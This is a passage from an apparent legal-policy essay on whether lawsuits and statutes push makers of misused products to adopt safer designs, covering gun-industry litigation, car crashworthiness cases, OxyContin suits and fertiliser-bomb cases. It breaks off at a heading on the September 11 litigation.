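In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. He used a Bushmaster XM15-E2S, a semi-automatic rifle from a brand owned by Remington. The rifle had worked as intended and the shooting was a crime, so the victims' families could not use the design-defect exception and sued over the rifle's advertising instead.

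Bushmaster's advertisements showed special forces carrying its rifles and praised the rifles' value in offensive combat. One included the line "consider your man card reissued". The families argued that the marketing was an unfair trade practice because it promoted illegal violence. They also had to connect the advertisements to the massacre, so they alleged that the gunman had dreamed of joining the army as a child, was especially susceptible to military advertising, and had chosen this rifle for its military image over other guns he could have used.

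Connecticut's Supreme Court voted four to three in 2019 to let the marketing claim proceed. It read "applicable" as "capable of being applied" and held that Congress must have known that consumer-protection laws, more than gun laws, had traditionally governed the marketing of dangerous goods. It also noted that in PLCAA's findings Congress objected to liability for harm "solely caused by others", whereas the families blamed the company's own conduct. The court considered its ruling consistent with *Beretta* because Connecticut courts had applied the trade-practices law to gun sales before.

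The families settled for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the gunman, which was probably the weakest part of their case. Remington had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and again in 2020, when it broke up and sold its businesses. Its four insurers paid the settlement, which used up the available coverage. The families also won the right to publish internal company documents they had obtained in discovery.

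By then Remington no longer existed, so it had no marketing to change, and the plaintiffs had never asked for changes to the rifle itself. Everytown Law complains that many manufacturers still advertise with military imagery and place their guns in violent video games. The settlement may have had more effect through insurance, since an insurer that has paid out a full policy has good reason to ask the next gun maker about its advertisements, but there is little public evidence on whether insurers do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that after the Connecticut ruling, California and New Jersey passed laws placing new duties on the gun industry.

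A smaller case led an online ammunition seller to commit to a more specific safeguard. Before the 2018 shooting at Santa Fe High School in Texas, the 17-year-old accused of killing ten people had bought more than 150 rounds of ammunition from the website Luckygunner, which did not check his age. Survivors sued, and the Texas Supreme Court refused to end the case. In 2023 Luckygunner settled and agreed to maintain an age-verification system.

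### Smith and Wesson v. Mexico

Mexico tried to use the exception against manufacturers that had not broken any sales law directly. In 2021 it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor over cartel violence. Mexico issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, and its government says up to 90% of the guns it recovers at crime scenes came from the United States.

Mexico's basic complaint was that the companies had not taken reasonable care to prevent trafficking, which is the kind of claim PLCAA bars. To fit the exception, Mexico alleged that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by American dealers. Federal law treats anyone who aids a federal crime as having committed it, so a manufacturer that did this would itself have violated a gun-sales law. A federal appeals court accepted the theory in 2024, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados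 Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

Justice Elena Kagan explained that aiding a crime requires an affirmative act and an intention that the crime succeed. A merchant who merely knows that some customers will misuse his goods is not an accomplice. She compared two earlier cases. In 1943 the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. The pharmacy gave him discounts and pressed him to buy more, even though federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. In 2023 the Court dismissed a suit by victims of an Islamic State attack against Twitter and other social-media companies. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their platforms and had done too little to remove them, but they had given the group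 no special help.

The justices thought Mexico's allegations were much closer to the Twitter case:

- **Supplying crooked dealers.** The manufacturers sold to distributors, who then supplied the dealers. Mexico did not name the dealers or explain how the manufacturers would have identified them.
- **Failing to control dealers.** Mexico wanted the companies to ban bulk sales and sales from dealers' homes, and to monitor dealers. The Court treated the lack of such controls as a failure to act, which rarely amounts to aiding a crime.
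- **Design and marketing.** Mexico objected to military-style rifles, to pistols with names such as "El Jefe", and to serial numbers that criminals could remove. Law-abiding customers also buy those guns, and federal law does not require a serial number that nobody can remove.

Kagan accepted that responsible manufacturers might well impose some of the controls Mexico wanted. But a manufacturer does not lose its immunity just because it knows traffickers are getting its guns and does nothing, even if it could reduce their supply.

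The Court did not decide whether the manufacturers' conduct was too remote from the cartels' crimes to be a proximate cause. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested separately that PLCAA might require a court to have already found the company guilty of or liable for the underlying violation. If a majority adopted that view, few suits could use the exception. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the main flaw in Mexico's complaint was its failure to identify a particular statutory violation. In her view, Congress had left companies liable for breaching duties imposed by legislatures rather than those created by judges.

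Plaintiffs have done better when they could point to a particular sale or product. In January 2026 a jury returned a $10.5 million verdict against Walmart for selling a gun to an employee who had shown obvious signs of mental illness. Baltimore won $62 million in 2025 from Hanover Armory, a distributor of kits for building untraceable "ghost guns". In July 2026 a court ordered another kit seller to pay more than $100 million over the death of a Kentucky teenager who had bought a kit online, according to ABC News' *Ghost gun company ordered to pay $100M in death of Kentucky teen* (2026).

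PLCAA may not protect kit sellers at all if their kits are not firearms. If the kits are firearms, selling them without a background check may break federal law and trigger the exception. A large verdict could also exceed what a small seller owns.

### The state responsibility laws

Since 2021, ten states have passed laws that create duties of the kind Jackson described. New York was first, followed by Delaware, New Jersey, California, Hawaii, Washington, Colorado, Illinois, Maryland and Connecticut. New York requires gun companies to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from being sold, possessed or used unlawfully in the state. These include screening and inventory checks to prevent theft and straw purchases. Several of the other laws also make manufacturers responsible for checking that their dealers take precautions. Injured people can sue under most of these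 laws, but not under New Jersey's or Maryland's.

These responsibility laws restore much of the duty of care that PLCAA had made unenforceable. A manufacturer that ignored its dealers' practices had merely failed to act under the aiding-and-abetting theory, but that failure can itself violate a responsibility law. The plaintiff must still show that the company acted knowingly, so the exception remains narrower than ordinary negligence.

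The industry's trade association, the NSSF, has challenged many of the laws in court. In 2025 the federal appeals court for New York upheld that state's law against a claim that it was invalid in all circumstances. The judges held that PLCAA did not preempt the law, and that "reasonable" was a familiar enough legal standard for companies to follow. Judge Dennis Jacobs called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run PLCAA" and agreed only because *Beretta* bound him.

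In 2024 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the part of that state's law that banned the sale and marketing of "abnormally dangerous" gun products, so Everytown Law overstates how well the laws have fared in court when it maintains that none of the challenges has succeeded. The NSSF lost in Delaware, Washington and Hawaii because judges ruled that it lacked standing, so those rulings did not settle whether the laws were valid. Few plaintiffs have used the laws so far, and it is too early to measure any effect on shootings.

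### Glock's convertible pistols

The suits against Glock are the best available test of whether litigation can change a gun's design. Glock makes semi-automatic pistols, which fire once per trigger pull, but a cheap, illegal device made by others can turn one into a machine gun. Police recovered 11,088 conversion devices of all kinds between 2019 and 2023, more than half of them in 2023, according to federal figures cited by the website Smoking Gun. In November 2026, detectives in a single Minnesota county announced that they had seized nearly 1,000 (O'Neal, 2026, *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*).

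The plaintiffs accuse Glock of knowing about the problem for years and still selling a design that criminals could easily convert. An ordinary design-defect claim would probably fail, because PLCAA treats a criminal who deliberately fires a gun as the sole legal cause of the injury. Chicago therefore sued in 2024 under Illinois's responsibility law. In September 2025 a Cook County judge refused to dismiss the case, rejecting Glock's arguments that PLCAA and the Second Amendment invalidated the Illinois law. The judge also thought that excusing Glock because criminals had converted the guns would let manufacturers evade the law while knowingly endangering the public. A New Jersey court has also let that state's suit against Glock proceed.

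Minnesota has no responsibility law of this kind, but its suit against Glock survived a motion to dismiss in August 2025. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office complained in *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock* (2025) that Glock had still not changed its design and was promoting the "fun" of firing its pistols automatically. The case was still pending in mid-November 2026. Delaware's attorney general also sued Glock in October 2026, as Reynolds (2026) reported in *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*.

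California took the more direct route of legislation. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1127, which bans sales of Glocks and similarly designed pistols from 1 July 2026, according to the magazine Hook & Barrel. Days later, Glock announced that it would discontinue most of its existing models. It planned to start shipping a redesigned line, the V Series, in December.

### Was it the lawsuits or the ban?

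Glock did not publicly attribute the change to either. It described "a strategic decision to reduce our current commercial portfolio", in a statement quoted in Gun Tests' *Glock Discontinues Almost All Current Pistol Lines, Rolls Out ‘V’ Series*. It said the new line would "establish a baseline of products while simplifying our processes", as quoted in The Firearm Blog's *Say Goodbye to Glock, Say Hello to Glock V*. This is probably partly true, since some of the discontinued pistols sold in small numbers. But Glock also had a commercial reason not to credit its opponents, because Smith and Wesson had faced a boycott in 2000 after it publicly agreed to make safer guns.

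Few outsiders thought that explanation was complete. The trade publication The Shooting Wire thought Glock had long wanted a shorter product list but that the California ban had "doubtlessly" sped up the change. The gun-rights site Bearing Arms, in *Gun World Buzzing Over Glock's Decision to Discontinue Dozens of Models* (2025), attributed the decision to both the lawsuits and the bans. So did the gun-control group Everytown Support Fund, although its political arm had written the California bill and its lawyers had an interest in the litigation.

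The timing is evidence that the ban prompted the change, but weaker evidence than it first appears. Glock could hardly have designed a new line and prepared to ship it within two months of Newsom's signature, so the work must have started earlier, when the bill and several suits were both pending. It is also hard to explain the scale of the change by California's ban alone. Only a handful of older Glock models were still legal to sell there, yet the company replaced most of its American range. It may have worried about suits in other states, or expected other states to copy the ban, as Connecticut, Maryland and New York later did.

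A ban also creates a simpler incentive than a lawsuit, because it sets a date after which sales stop, while a suit threatens an uncertain payment several years away. But a suit can make a company pay for guns it has already sold, and an adverse ruling makes it harder for the company to deny knowing about the danger. The ban was probably the larger immediate cause of the redesign. The suits probably added pressure, but Chicago's had been running for more than a year without producing a visible change in design.

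It is not yet clear how well the redesign works. The Shooting Wire expected the new parts to prevent conversion, but a contact at Glock told a reviewer quoted by Smoking Gun only that the pistols would be "harder to convert". Everytown Support Fund wanted to see test results before calling the change a success. Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban* reports that, according to Glock's court filing, Connecticut officials gave no clear answer when the company asked whether certain pistols violated the state's new ban. A company that cannot find out whether a safeguard is good enough has less reason to pay for it. The redesign also does not change the older pistols that people already own.

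The bans may not last. A federal judge temporarily blocked Connecticut's in October 2026 (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). The Justice Department has sued California, arguing that the Second Amendment does not allow a state to ban the country's most popular type of handgun. Glock sued Maryland over its ban in November (Knighton, 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*). If judges strike down the bans, the lawsuits against gun makers will become the main legal pressure to change the design. Those lawsuits may be easier to defend under the Second Amendment because they don't directly stop anyone from buying a pistol.

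### The SIG Sauer P320 and New Hampshire's shield

Owners of SIG Sauer's P320 pistol, many of them police officers, have sued the New Hampshire gun maker, saying that the pistol fired when nobody had pulled the trigger. The company denies that this can happen. PLCAA offers it little protection because these plaintiffs blame the pistol itself rather than a criminal's use of it.

Juries have disagreed about SIG Sauer's P320 pistol. In 2024, a federal jury in Georgia awarded one owner $2.35 million, and a Philadelphia jury awarded another $11 million. David Cole, a sheriff's deputy in Maine, sued after his holstered pistol shot him in the leg (Weidmayer, 2026, *Trial begins for Maine deputy suing Sig Sauer after being shot*). The jury found no defect (Simpson, 2026, *Jury Finds No Gun Defect, Sides With Sig Sauer*). But in November 2026, a federal jury in New York sided with Michael Colwell,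 a police officer whose P320 had also gone off in its holster. SIG Sauer plans to appeal that verdict, according to AmmoSight's *Sig Sauer to Seek Post-Trial Relief, Appeal New York P320 Verdict* (2026).

The company has also won without a trial. It announced in *Federal Court of Appeals Orders Dismissal of P320 Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) that the judges were unanimous. It reported in *Georgia State Court Dismisses P320 Case* (2026) that a police officer in another case had admitted that the trigger was pulled. The mixed results are unsurprising because each plaintiff has to prove what happened to one pistol in a few seconds, often without a witness.

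In May 2025, while dozens of these claims were pending in New Hampshire, Governor Kelly Ayotte signed a law that bars product-liability suits against gun makers over the absence of certain optional features. These include an external safety, a loaded-chamber indicator and the magazine disconnect that would have saved Josh Adames. Plaintiffs can still sue over manufacturing defects, and the law does not apply to cases that were already under way.

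The law is narrower than PLCAA, but it covers injuries that PLCAA does not. Plaintiffs often support a design-defect claim with a safer alternative, even where state law does not require one. For a pistol that allegedly fires by itself, the obvious alternative is one with an external safety. Under the new law, a New Hampshire plaintiff can no longer base a claim on that feature. Enrique Chavez, a Los Angeles police officer, made such a claim in an earlier case against Glock, after his three-year-old son found his pistol in the car and fired it, paralysing him. He argued that a manual safety, a grip safety or a heavier trigger pull could have stopped the child. A California appeals court revived his suit in 2012, and Glock later settled.

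New Hampshire's law does not control cases decided under other states' laws, so it could not prevent a verdict like Colwell's. It may mainly lead new plaintiffs to sue outside SIG Sauer's home state. The company still has to consider juries elsewhere when deciding whether to add an external safety, because it sells the same pistol across the country.

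## Cars and OxyContin: makers who blamed the user without a statute to protect them

Carmakers and Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, never had a statute like PLCAA. They asked judges for similar protection, arguing that a company is liable for harm from its product only when people use it as intended. An important court rejected the carmakers' argument within two years of their best-known victory, but Purdue kept winning with its version for most of a decade.

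### Is a crash part of a car's intended use?

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side collapsed and killed him. General Motors had built the station wagon on an X-shaped frame without steel rails along the sides, and his widow argued that side rails would have protected him better. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled against her in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966).

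The judges accepted that General Motors could foresee crashes but held that this did not matter, because "the intended purpose of an automobile does not include its participation in collisions". They added that the company also knew people sometimes drive into lakes, and nobody expected it to fit pontoons. They said legislatures could require cars that were safe in a crash if the public wanted them.

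The case ended on the complaint alone, so General Motors never had to produce its crash tests or say what side rails would have cost. Judge Roger Kiley dissented because he thought a carmaker should give reasonable protection against accidents it can foresee and a careful driver cannot avoid. More than 45,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads at the time. Kiley also pointed out that General Motors had advertised the side rails on its 1959 Oldsmobile as "added protection against impacts on the body sides".

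Texas courts had already used similar reasoning in cases of car misuse. One had excused General Motors for an ignition switch that let the driver remove the key while the engine was running. Leaving a running car unattended was illegal, and the court would not presume that the company should have expected drivers to break the law.

Erling Larsen's case involved the same company but a different part. In February 1964 he had a head-on collision in a Chevrolet Corvair, and the impact drove the steering shaft back into his head. The shaft was solid and began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tyres, so it took the force of the crash first. Larsen claimed that the shaft had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision.

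The Eighth Circuit, a different federal appeals court, let the plaintiff sue in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). The judges thought the company's idea of intended use was unrealistic, because people buy cars to drive on busy roads and some of them will crash. The court cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are eventually in an accident that injures or kills someone. A manufacturer that knows those odds has to take reasonable care to limit the injuries, whether or not the driver was at fault.

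The ruling did not require manufacturers to build cars that were accident-proof or could float, and it made them pay only for the extra injury caused by a defective design. If a crash would have broken the driver's leg anyway and the steering shaft also fractured his skull, the company owes damages only for the skull fracture. General Motors objected that juries would struggle to separate the two injuries, and the court answered that juries already made similar divisions in other cases. This is a sensible measure for deterrence, because a better design would have prevented the extra injury but not the rest.

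In 1974, the Seventh Circuit acknowledged in *Nanda v. Ford Motor Company* that courts were still divided between the two approaches. *Larsen* became the leading case, and the court in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* called it the landmark decision. Carmakers had relied on judicial opinions that other judges were free to reject, while gun makers would lose PLCAA's protection only if Congress changed the law.

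### What made cars safer

Federal safety standards for cars date from 1966, when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act a few months after *Evans*. Under one of its clauses, a company that meets those standards can still face lawsuits under state law. When General Motors argued in *Larsen* that safety design was now a matter for regulators, the court cited that clause in reply.

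General Motors fixed the hazard that injured Larsen more than a year before he won his case. In November 1966, *The General Motors Energy-Absorbing Steering Column*, by the company engineer Skeels (1966), described a new column that absorbs the force of a crash, which was standard on all the company's 1967 cars. The change came soon after the court in *Evans* ruled that the company had no legal duty to make it. Congress had held hearings on car safety, and a federal law was plainly on its way. The prospect of regulation explains the timing much better than the lawsuits do, although the company may also have doubted that *Evans* would last.

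John Graham reached a similar conclusion in research that Polinsky and Shavell summarise. He ran a regression on motor vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988 to test whether they fell as liability grew. More liability was associated with slightly more deaths, but the association was not statistically significant, and Graham concluded that any benefit was too small to detect in national figures.

Besides the Pinto's fuel tank, his case studies covered Ford transmissions, the roll bar on the Jeep CJ, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. Manufacturers acted mainly because they feared losing their reputation with customers or because regulators pressured them. Lawsuits contributed partly through the bad publicity they brought.

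The stricter federal standard of 1977 applied only to new cars, but Ford also modified the fuel tanks of older Pintos, even though plaintiffs could have presented this as an admission of guilt. Polinsky and Shavell take this as a sign that Ford was not acting out of fear of lawsuits. That inference is only moderately strong, because each repair also reduced the risk of a fire that could lead to a claim.

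There is better evidence that regulation made cars safer. Lloyd Orr, using data on fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, concluded that the new federal rules had saved as many as 9,200 lives. Graham also considered regulation a main reason for the fall in deaths. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, disagrees. Its *Driven to Safety* (2017) calls litigation "the most consistent and powerful force" for stronger safety standards. Graham's cases do not support that claim for cars. They also cannot show how carmakers would have behaved if *Evans* had remained the rule everywhere, because most of these improvements came when regulators and plaintiffs were both active.

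### Purdue's case against its own customers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved OxyContin in late 1995. The pill released the opioid oxycodone slowly, so one tablet could contain up to 80 milligrams, compared with 10 in the strongest Percocet, an older painkiller. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) recounts that the FDA let the pill's maker, Purdue, say that slow release was "believed to reduce" the drug's appeal to abusers, although no clinical trial had tested the idea. Users soon found they could crush a tablet and snort or inject the whole dose at once. Sales rose from $45 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2002.

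Purdue blamed the people who crushed the pills. Richard Sackler, then the company's president and a member of the family that owned it, wrote in a 2001 email, "We have to hammer on the abusers in every way possible." The email was quoted in a court filing by Massachusetts. Purdue's lawyers did the same in court, opening one brief to the Ohio Supreme Court by saying that the plaintiff was a convicted felon with a history of forging prescriptions.

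Blaming the user had a legal basis in the wrongful-conduct rule, which stops people from suing over injuries that result directly from their own deliberate crimes. In 2002 a West Virginia judge dismissed a suit over the death of Rebecca Allen because her "unlawful and immoral acts" were the proximate cause of her overdose, according to HarrisMartin's *Oxycontin Manufacturer Granted Summary Judgment in Wrongful Death Case* (2002). Showing that the company could have foreseen the misuse doesn't help the plaintiff under this rule, or under PLCAA's later rule for guns fired in a crime.

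Patients and their families filed more than 1,400 suits between April 2001 and January 2007, and judges ended most of those that Purdue fought before trial. Misuse was only one of the reasons:

- **FDA approval.** Plaintiffs found it hard to prove that a drug was defectively designed when the FDA had approved it.
- **Doctors.** A drug company generally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. Some doctors testified that a stronger warning would not have changed what they prescribed.
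- **Other drugs.** Many plaintiffs had taken several painkillers, so they could not easily blame one manufacturer.
- **Individual histories.** Judges refused to combine the claims into class actions because each patient's story was different.

It is therefore hard to say how many cases the misuse defence decided by itself. It probably also worked indirectly, by making plaintiffs unattractive to juries and to the law firms that would have had to fund their cases.

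In December 2003 Purdue issued a press release headlined "65-0", its win-loss record in the cases so far. James Jones, a federal judge in Virginia who ruled for the company, asked in 2004 whether it had oversold OxyContin for profit, and wrote that the cases before him "do not answer those questions", Insurance Journal reported.

One group of about 5,000 patients did better, settling with Purdue in 2007 for $75 million, or roughly $15,000 each. Their law firm had spent millions on the litigation, questioned dozens of witnesses and obtained millions of pages of documents, and a criminal investigation was also putting pressure on Purdue. The settlement was confidential and did not make the news, so it could do little to encourage other plaintiffs.

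That investigation ended in May 2007, when Purdue pleaded guilty to a felony. It admitted falsely promoting OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers, "with the intent to defraud or mislead". It had made these claims to doctors, and in court it had blamed the people who abused the drug. Purdue paid more than $600 million, about 90% of its profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and Purdue paid their fines. By 2009 OxyContin sales had reached almost $3 billion a year.

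### Why governments did better

Smokers had been losing lawsuits against tobacco companies for forty years when Mississippi tried a different kind of suit in 1994. The state asked for the money it had spent on treating poor patients with smoking-related illnesses. The companies could not tell a jury that the state had chosen to take the risk, as they could with a smoker. Other states followed, and by the end of 1998 the industry had agreed to pay them about $246 billion.

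West Virginia used this approach against Purdue in 2001 and settled for $10 million in 2004. Another 26 states and the District of Columbia settled for $19.5 million in 2007. These were small sums for a company with billions in sales. Public Health Law Watch's *Will Public Health Litigation Help to Solve the Opioid Crisis?* (2017) explains that the later government suits looked more promising than the patients' suits, where FDA approval and the actions of users and doctors had been obstacles.

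By 2019 nearly 2,000 cities and counties had sued opioid manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies in cases before one federal judge, Dan Polster. The companies argued that they had not caused the local governments' losses. Polster refused to end the cases on that ground, according to BenefitsPRO's *MDL judge rejects key defenses in rulings ahead of opioid trial* (2019). He thought a jury could reasonably find that the growth in prescription opioids had caused the harm, and that the harm was an expected result of the companies' alleged conduct.

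His reasoning resembles that in *Larsen*, where the judges considered how many cars crash, which made any one driver's mistake unimportant to the company's duty. In the early OxyContin suits, judges instead considered how one patient had obtained and taken the drug, and often found a crime. A county's claim covers thousands of users, and at that scale some misuse is as predictable as car crashes. The misuse defence lasted longer for Purdue than for carmakers partly because so many of the first plaintiffs were individuals who had broken the law.

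### The 2026 settlement

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. Mulvihill (2026) reported in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal sentence* that most of the suits against the company did not name a sum, but those that did sought more than $40 trillion in total. In 2024, the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject an earlier deal that would have protected the Sacklers even from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it.

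A bankruptcy judge approved a new plan in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, an account by the company's own lawyers, gives most of the terms:

- **Money.** Creditors receive about $7.4 billion, most of it for fighting the opioid epidemic. The Sacklers contribute $6.5 billion to $7 billion of this over 15 years.
- **Victims.** Up to $865 million goes to individuals. Mulvihill put the expected payments at about $8,000 to $16,000 each, and some victims fear getting nothing because they cannot find old prescriptions.
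- **Lawsuits.** Creditors who give up their claims against the Sacklers get a larger payment. Those who refuse can still sue the family, as Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* explains.
- **The business.** A new company, Knoa Pharma, has taken over Purdue's operations. It does not have to maximise profits, and an independent monitor checks that it obeys restrictions on its opioid business.
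- **Documents.** Millions of internal Purdue documents will become public.

The Sacklers paid $1.5 billion on the settlement's first day. They owe $500 million in both May 2027 and May 2028, and $400 million in May 2029, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*. Connecticut, which expects about $64 million in total, was due to receive its first payment in autumn 2026, its attorney general's office told the Hartford Business Journal in *Purdue Pharma dissolved as $7.4B opioid settlement takes effect*.

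Purdue also pleaded guilty to federal crimes a second time. It admitted telling the authorities that it had an effective programme to keep its drugs off the black market when it did not. The penalties came to $8.3 billion, but the government agreed to collect only $225 million so that more would be left for other claims. Prosecutors charged no individuals. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo remarked that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence" when she sentenced the company in April 2026.

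The delay weakened the deterrent in two ways. First, companies give little weight to payments decades away. At a discount rate of 5%, Purdue's managers in 2001 would have valued a dollar due in 2026 at about 30 cents. Second, money left the company in the meantime. The Sacklers took out about $10.7 billion between 2008 and 2018, though they said nearly half went on taxes for the business. By the time of the bankruptcy, Purdue could not have paid for the harm on any plausible estimate, and most of the settlement had to come from its owners.

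The family's contribution is still large and could exceed what they kept from those eleven years after tax. But that comparison leaves out anything they earned by investing the money, and they have until 2041 to pay. A congressional committee estimated their net worth at $11 billion in 2021, according to *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (Mulvihill, 2026).

### The 2010 pill and the move to heroin

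In August 2010 Purdue replaced the original OxyContin with a tablet that was much harder to crush and turned into a gel in water. No court had ordered the change. The early suits had attacked the pill's design, but those claims had mostly failed, and in 2004 a Florida judge had found no evidence of a design defect.

Purdue presented the new tablet as a way to reduce abuse. It also had a commercial reason to switch, because its patents on the original were due to expire in 2013. In April of that year, the FDA announced that it would not approve generic copies of the original, since the risk of abuse now outweighed its benefits. The new tablet therefore helped protect Purdue from cheaper competitors, and it is impossible to say how much the threat of lawsuits contributed to the decision to switch.

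The new pill was harder to abuse, but many people who had been abusing the old one were already addicted. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) investigated what happened to them. Like PLCAA, the new pill reached every state at once, so there were no unaffected states for comparison. But some states had much more OxyContin misuse than others before 2010. If the new pill pushed users towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in those states.

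Alpert and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose most in the states with the highest initial rates of misuse, and that the gap opened immediately after the change. They attribute a substantial share of the national increase in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new pill. They found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell in the more exposed states, possibly because users also moved to other opioids such as fentanyl, which is more dangerous.

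States with a lot of OxyContin misuse may have differed in other ways, such as how quickly heroin dealers were expanding there. The timing makes this explanation less likely, because a separate trend would have had to speed up just as the pill changed. In *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula made the same comparison over a longer period and found that deaths from synthetic opioids also rose more in the states with more misuse. They conclude that the new pill helped the illegal market grow. This later result is less certain, because other things had more time to affect the states differently.

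Neither comparison can detect a benefit that all states shared equally. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Alpert cautioned that the new pill might stop some people from starting to abuse opioids and so save lives later.

That possibility makes the date of the change important. By 2010, Purdue had been selling the original tablet for about 14 years. If it had sold a crush-resistant version from the start, fewer people might have become addicted by crushing tablets, and fewer would have needed a replacement drug. The failure of the early suits removed one of the pressures that might have led Purdue to make the change sooner.

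Liability would not necessarily have led Purdue to take the heroin deaths into account. A manufacturer expects to pay only for the harm that a court will trace to its product, which may be far less than the total. It therefore saves money when its product causes fewer injuries, even if its former customers then die from a drug bought from a dealer. The gap between traced and total harm was probably small for the steering column, because a driver with a safer column has no reason to look for a more dangerous car.

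## Fertiliser bombs and the attacks of 11 September 2001: mass killing with ordinary products

In February 1993 terrorists set off a fertiliser bomb in the garage under the World Trade Center, killing six people. In April 1995 another fertiliser bomb destroyed the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City and killed 168. The Oklahoma City victims and the owner of the World Trade Center sued the companies they believed had made the fertiliser. These suits are the closest American precedents for catastrophic misuse, because the product was ordinary and the buyers meant to kill many strangers with it.

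No statute shielded fertiliser makers. Judges dismissed both suits anyway, before discovery.

### Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives

Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that the explosives industry also uses. The Oklahoma City plaintiffs accused ICI Explosives of selling an explosive grade of it, mislabelled as fertiliser, through a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. They said that ICI should have mixed in an additive to prevent detonation, or should not have sold the chemical as fertiliser at all. They also alleged that the industry had known of the danger for decades. One speaker at a trade symposium in the early 1970s, chaired by an employee of the ICI group, had raised the possibility that malicious people could cause big explosions with ordinary fertiliser.

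In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc*, Chief Judge David Russell (1996) ruled that the bombing was a superseding cause. Under Oklahoma law, such a cause must be independent of the company's conduct, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. Russell thought the bombing met all three conditions. Selling fertiliser does not prompt anyone to plan a bombing, and the bombers' crime directly caused the deaths even if ICI's product had made it easier.

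He accepted that ICI could have foreseen that a terrorist might use its product in a bomb somewhere in the United States. But he required a higher level of foreseeability, and ICI had no reason to suspect the customers of a rural cooperative.

This reasoning turned one of the plaintiffs' most serious accusations into a point in ICI's favour. Russell thought that ICI would expect the buyers to be farmers because the label said fertiliser. In his view, ICI would have had more reason to expect a bomber if it had honestly labelled the product as explosive grade and sold it in New York or Washington.

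The plaintiffs also tried to show that ICI had broken explosives laws. But Congress had left ammonium nitrate out of its 1970 explosives law so that farmers could keep buying it without a permit, and federal regulations exempted fertiliser sold for its intended purpose. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma, upheld the dismissal in 1998 because it agreed that the bombing was a superseding cause.

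### Port Authority v. Arcadian

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center, could point to a safeguard that Samuel Porter had patented in 1968. His method made ammonium nitrate fertiliser non-detonable by adding 5% to 10% of another fertiliser, and one of the patent's stated purposes was to deter bombers. The Port Authority said the extra cost was nominal, and after 1985 any manufacturer could use the method without paying a royalty.

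It also had evidence that governments took the danger seriously. After protesters bombed a University of Wisconsin building, several state legislatures considered bills to make an additive compulsory, but fertiliser companies opposed the bills and none passed. Britain and Ireland restricted the composition of ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 1972. Belgium, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands banned some types, and Peru stopped sales in 1992 after a terrorist campaign.

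The trial judge, William Bassler, said at a hearing, "I can't believe a jury not bringing recovery on the facts of this case." He then dismissed the suit before it reached a jury. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, upheld his decision in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999).

The appeals court held that the manufacturers owed the Port Authority no duty of care. Their fertiliser was not explosive by itself, and a company that supplies a harmless raw material does not have to stop buyers from turning it into something dangerous. New Jersey holds manufacturers responsible for some foreseeable misuse, but the judges thought this bombing had been only a remote possibility. They counted one accidental explosion about 50 years earlier, one American attack almost 30 years earlier, and scattered attacks abroad. The companies' own knowledge of those attacks did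 not matter, because the legal test was what the industry could reasonably have anticipated.

New York's rule was even less favourable to the Port Authority. Under it, a manufacturer is not liable if someone substantially alters its product and the alteration creates the danger, however foreseeable the alteration was. The court relied partly on a 1988 case about poisoned Tylenol capsules. A federal judge had ruled that Johnson & Johnson had no duty to design the painkiller to resist tampering, although someone had poisoned capsules in the same way four years before the poisoning in that case.

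The Third Circuit also found that the terrorists' acts were a superseding cause. It rejected a further claim that the manufacturers should have told dealers to check why customers wanted fertiliser, because it could not presume that a dealer's questions would have stopped such determined terrorists.

Judge William Hoeveler agreed with the result but warned that it rested on the lack of foreseeability, which he called a "slender and temporal reed". He suggested that experience and the failure to use available safeguards might one day create a new duty. That is plausible under the rules in New Jersey and Oklahoma, since each bombing makes the next one easier to foresee. Greater foreseeability would make no difference under New York's rule on altered products.

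### In re September 11 Litigation

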